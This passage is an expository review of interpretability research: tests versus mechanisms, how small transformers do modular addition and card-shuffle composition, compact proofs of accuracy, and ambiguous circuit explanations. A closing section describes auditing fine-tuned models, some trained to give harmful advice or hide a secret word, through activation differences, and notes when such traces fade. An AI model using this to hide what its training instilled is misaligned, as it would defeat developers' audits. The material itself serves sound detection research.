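A simple classifier could predict answers from the network's activations before the network itself got them right, but with low accuracy. With sentences, it was correct 5.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for a baseline based on how common each answer was. With symbols, it was correct 10.2% of the time, against a baseline of 4.6%. Lam-Muir points out that the experiment does not show that the network had been building the necessary machinery all along, and concludes that neither the scores nor these predictions identify the computation it learned. The study covers one small artificial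 world, and the two kinds of question differed in several ways, so the results don't show what made sentences so much harder.

If the intended behaviour is a rule about inputs and outputs, tests don't need to reveal the mechanism, because a network's outputs are the only direct evidence of whether it follows that rule. Two networks that answer all 9,409 additions correctly are equally correct, however differently they work inside and however long they took to learn. Researchers also have to check any internal signal against behaviour before they can trust it, as with Wang and colleagues' alarm.

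The reply is strongest when testers can try every input, and still strong when they can sample from the situations in which people will use the network. It is weaker for rare inputs, new situations and models that recognize tests. A network that has passed 3,000 tests on sums below 97 could still output either 23 or 96 for 60 + 60. Predicting which answer it will give without running it on that sum would require evidence about how it adds.

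## Tests of the internal mechanism, and proofs

Suppose a researcher looks inside the network trained only on sums below 97 and finds that it represents the numbers 0 to 96 as evenly spaced points on a circle and adds by moving around it. Moving past 96 returns to 0, so the researcher can predict that 60 + 60 will give 23. If the numbers instead lie along a line that ends at 96, the likely answer is 96.

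The prediction is only as reliable as the researcher's account of the mechanism, which is easy to get wrong even in very small networks.

### How a small network adds

The best-known account of this kind is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a network's weights and activations to work out what algorithm it runs. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. The transformer memorized the training pairs quickly and generalized after about 10,000 passes over them.

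The network turns addition into rotation. For a chosen frequency k, it represents each number a by the angle wa, where w = 2πk ÷ 113. It then proceeds as follows:

1. The first weights convert the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The middle layers combine these to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. For the cosine, the formula is cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
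3. The last weights give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). This has its maximum, 1, when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For 60 + 60, the right answer modulo 113 is 7. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

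Sums of these five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. When the researchers instead removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the five sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

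*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the middle layer's neurons produce the scores that the algorithm requires. Not every network uses this algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work that named it the "clock" and found an alternative, the "pizza". A single network can also contain more than one algorithm.

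### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. They used two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the output scores except the five waves and a constant. It falls as the rotation algorithm becomes good enough to give the right answers alone.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only the five waves. A lookup table is spread over all the frequencies, so losing five hardly affects it. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to rely on rotation.

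These measures divided the training run into three phases:

| Phase | Passes over the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network built most of its rotation algorithm during the middle phase, with no visible change in its accuracy. Held-out accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed what was left of the lookup table.

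The weight norm fell in both the second and third phases, more sharply in the third. A rise in excluded loss is more specific evidence than a fall in the norm, because it means the network's answers on the training pairs have come to depend on five particular waves. These waves matter because combining them provably gives the right sum.

Nanda and colleagues could build such informative measures because they already knew an algorithm that solves the task and had found the five frequencies by studying the finished network. They could therefore calculate both losses only in hindsight. They acknowledge that the analysis took much manual work, that the measures apply to small networks on one task, and that they could not have predicted when the transition would happen. Nobody has a comparable formula for recognizing a ship or giving sound financial advice.

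Even these measures would not reveal the faulty answer key that makes every sum one too high. A network trained on that key could learn the same rotation with each wave shifted by one step, so the score for c would be cos(w(a + b + 1 − c)). Restricted loss calculated with the same key would fall as before.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is a group operation, a certain kind of rule for combining any two members of a set into a member of the same set. Combining two rearrangements of five cards is another. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and doing one after another always has the same result as a single one of the 120. A network can learn the table of 14,400 combinations much as it learns an addition table, and it also groks on this task.

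Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed an explanation of how it does so in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). A matrix can represent each shuffle, and multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. This generalizes the rotation algorithm, since a matrix can also represent a rotation. The network's output scores were correlated with those this comparison would produce.

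Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons respond the same way to every shuffle in a large batch, such as all the shuffles that move the card in position 5 to position 2. These batches are called cosets.

A simplified neuron shows how this could work. It helps to determine whether the combined shuffle takes the card in position 5 to position 1. The neuron adds up two numbers:

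| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added if the first shuffle takes the card there | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number added if the second shuffle moves the card there to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers cancel exactly when the two positions match, meaning that the card ends up in position 1. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of starting and final positions occur is enough to identify the combined shuffle.

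Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted their own account equally well. For example, counting the cosets that two shuffles share produces scores that correlate with those from the matrix comparison. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from one trivial case in which the "matrix" is a single number.

They then altered 128 trained networks to test their account. Swapping the weights for the two input shuffles cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 1%. Reversing the sign of one of the neuron's two numbers cut accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it at 100%, since the numbers still cancelled. They also replaced each ReLU unit with one that outputs the absolute value. In the coset account, a neuron has to distinguish zero from every other total, and a ReLU unit loses information by turning negative totals into zero. The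 replacement should therefore help, and it cut the average loss by a factor of about five million.

These tests seem convincing because the account predicted results that would otherwise be surprising. But Stander and colleagues warned that several theories can fit the same observations, and a later paper showed that their own theory was also incomplete.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A stricter test measures how much of a network's accuracy an explanation can guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

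Running all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, can prove how accurate such a network is. This takes a lot of computation but no understanding of how the network works. A compact proof uses an explanation of the network to avoid most of that computation. The researchers write a program that calculates a number from the weights, and they prove that this number can never exceed the true accuracy. For any part of the network that the explanation does not cover, the program must use the worst case. A wrong or incomplete explanation therefore can't make the guarantee false, though it can make it too weak to be useful, such as "at least 0%".

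The explanation in this case was simple. The network pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number that gets the most attention. Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of this explanation and applied them to 151 networks. Four of them gave these averages:

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
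|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the network's parts separately and check simplified inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the parts | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second strategy works because attention produces a weighted average. Suppose the input is 10, 50, 20, 30. If the network is right on every simplified list made from the largest number (50), the last number (30) and at most one of the others, it must be right on the original list. The program can therefore check combinations of three numbers instead of four. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

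Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, but among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks whose attention fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs partly because they assess both an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity.

A compact proof, unlike a norm, includes the specification, because the program compares the network's answers with the correct ones. No valid proof could guarantee accuracy above zero for a network trained on the faulty addition key.

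The main obstacle is small errors that the explanation does not cover. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, they usually add up to about 10, but a proof that includes no information about the signs must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several matrices and multiplied them together. The worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors do not build up.

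### Testing the explanations of shuffling

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the five-card shuffles. They concluded that both earlier accounts described real properties of individual neurons but did not explain how the neurons work together.

Their own account combines the two. The matrices do appear in the weights, but they act on a small set of points and only rearrange them. For shuffles of four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five cards, five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron tracks a pair of points. Many shuffles send a given point to the same place, and the neuron responds to those shuffles in the same way, which explains the cosets.

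It also explains why networks learn one type of 4-by-4 matrix much more often than another, which the first account had left unexplained. The more common type needs a set of only five points, so 5² = 25 neurons are enough, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons.

The proof program uses this account to build an idealized version of the network and calculates how far the right answer's score leads in that version. Because the ideal network is symmetric, checking one pair of shuffles establishes the lead for all 14,400 pairs. The program then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal scores. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 in the ideal network. If the differences could reduce that lead by at most 4, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the program counts the input as a failure, even though the network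 may well get it right.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and tried three proofs on each:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| The combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| The coset account alone | 0% | Not given |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to zero for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did depart from the account, for example by leaving out some of the pairs of points. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described, so without the proofs, researchers could easily have believed that one explanation applied to all of them.

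Saving about a second and a half has no practical value here, since anyone can check these networks' accuracy by running all the inputs. The proof is useful as a test of the explanation. A strong guarantee is good evidence that the explanation is nearly complete, because the program had to allow for everything the explanation left out. A weak guarantee is less informative, because the proof may be more pessimistic than necessary. Wu and colleagues accept that this may be true of their proof from the coset account.

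They also repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction as before. Passing this test was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing it could have refuted the account.

Later work has extended the method, but it is still far from working on large models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* interpreted the previously unexplained middle layer as approximating an integral. Wu and colleagues report that it used this idea to calculate limits on the network's error in time proportional to the network's size. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the main barrier to applying the method to larger models as the need to write each proof by hand. It explores building proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that automatically breaks activations down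 into simpler features.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves more limited statements, for instance that certain parts of an input keep receiving the most attention under any sufficiently small change to that input. Such a proof extends a finding about one input to nearby inputs, but it does not show that the model's answer is right.

### When several mechanisms fit

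Most research on larger networks relies on causal interventions, in which a researcher changes some activations and observes the effect on the output. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, takes the activations thought to hold some intermediate result in one run, and copies them into the other. If the proposed explanation is right, the output should change as though only that intermediate result had changed.

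In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied whether such tests lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list its possible circuits, the parts of the network that can do the task alone.

Researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network's units. Larger networks had more explanations, while training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Preferring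 simpler explanations still left more than one.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that a non-unique explanation can still be useful for predicting or controlling a network. If the only question is whether the network computes XOR, testing the four possible inputs answers it. The ambiguity is more serious when researchers use a mechanism to predict untested behaviour. An account based on a circle and one based on a line might both pass every intervention test on sums below 97, yet they predict different answers for 60 + 60.

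Evidence from language models is mixed on how serious the problem is. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words of different frequency. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words generally also worked on common ones, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that the computations differed. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable. Circuits that look different may therefore do the same thing or not, and a researcher has to test them on the same inputs to find out. Preferring the simpler circuit does not always help, because two explanations can be equally simple, as in an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*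 (2025) where a symmetry of the model exchanges them.

The type of intervention can also change the conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities in a model with 600 million parameters. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, so the model depended on the selected neurons. But replacing their values with those from a different capital question also had almost no effect, because the neurons had nearly the same values for every question. This second test gave no sign that the neurons held the answer.

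In a second experiment on three other models, Yavuz used two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower?" Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step made the models prefer the intermediate answer (France) to the final one (Paris) in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, copying either of two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 neurons was enough to produce this change. The experiment shows that these neurons can affect the answer, but not that any one group of them is the mechanism.

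### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Researchers can learn something about a fine-tuned language model without a full account of its mechanism, by comparing it with the original. In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how much such a comparison can reveal. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
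2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, in a middle layer, for each of the first five tokens. Average the differences over all the texts.
3. Translate each average difference into words by finding the tokens that the model associates with it.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and look at how its answers change.

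A model trained on risky financial advice produced words such as "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

To measure how informative these traces are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also send five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models. It then described what the fine-tuning was for, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5. The test covered 33 fine-tuned models built on seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some were trained on false facts, and others were trained to give harmful advice, hide a secret word or express a love of cats.

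| Agent | Identified the broad objective | Grade of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Without activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences identified the broad objective more than twice as often as the best agent that could only question the models. Activation differences are far more informative than a norm, and they could help a developer choose behavioural tests. If they revealed words about investments, for example, the developer would have good reason to ask the model for financial advice.

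But identifying the subject of a model's training does not show whether the model learned the intended behaviour. For a model trained on harmful medical advice, the agent could earn a 2, which counted as identifying the broad objective, just by recognizing that the training was about medicine. The activation differences of a model trained on excellent medical advice might yield similar words. Activation differences alone reliably revealed misaligned data or odd behaviour in only three of the six models trained on harmful advice. Even a complete description of the change would have to be compared with what the developers wanted, since a safety team might deliberately train a model to give bad advice.

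The traces may also be unusually clear in these models. Minder and colleagues found evidence that they come from overfitting to training examples that all share one subject. Adding a tenth as much unrelated text to the training examples weakened the traces considerably, and when the amounts were equal, the agents' average grade never rose above 2. Broad training, the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant, left few or no traces. A developer who finds no trace after such training can't conclude that the model's behaviour has stayed the same.
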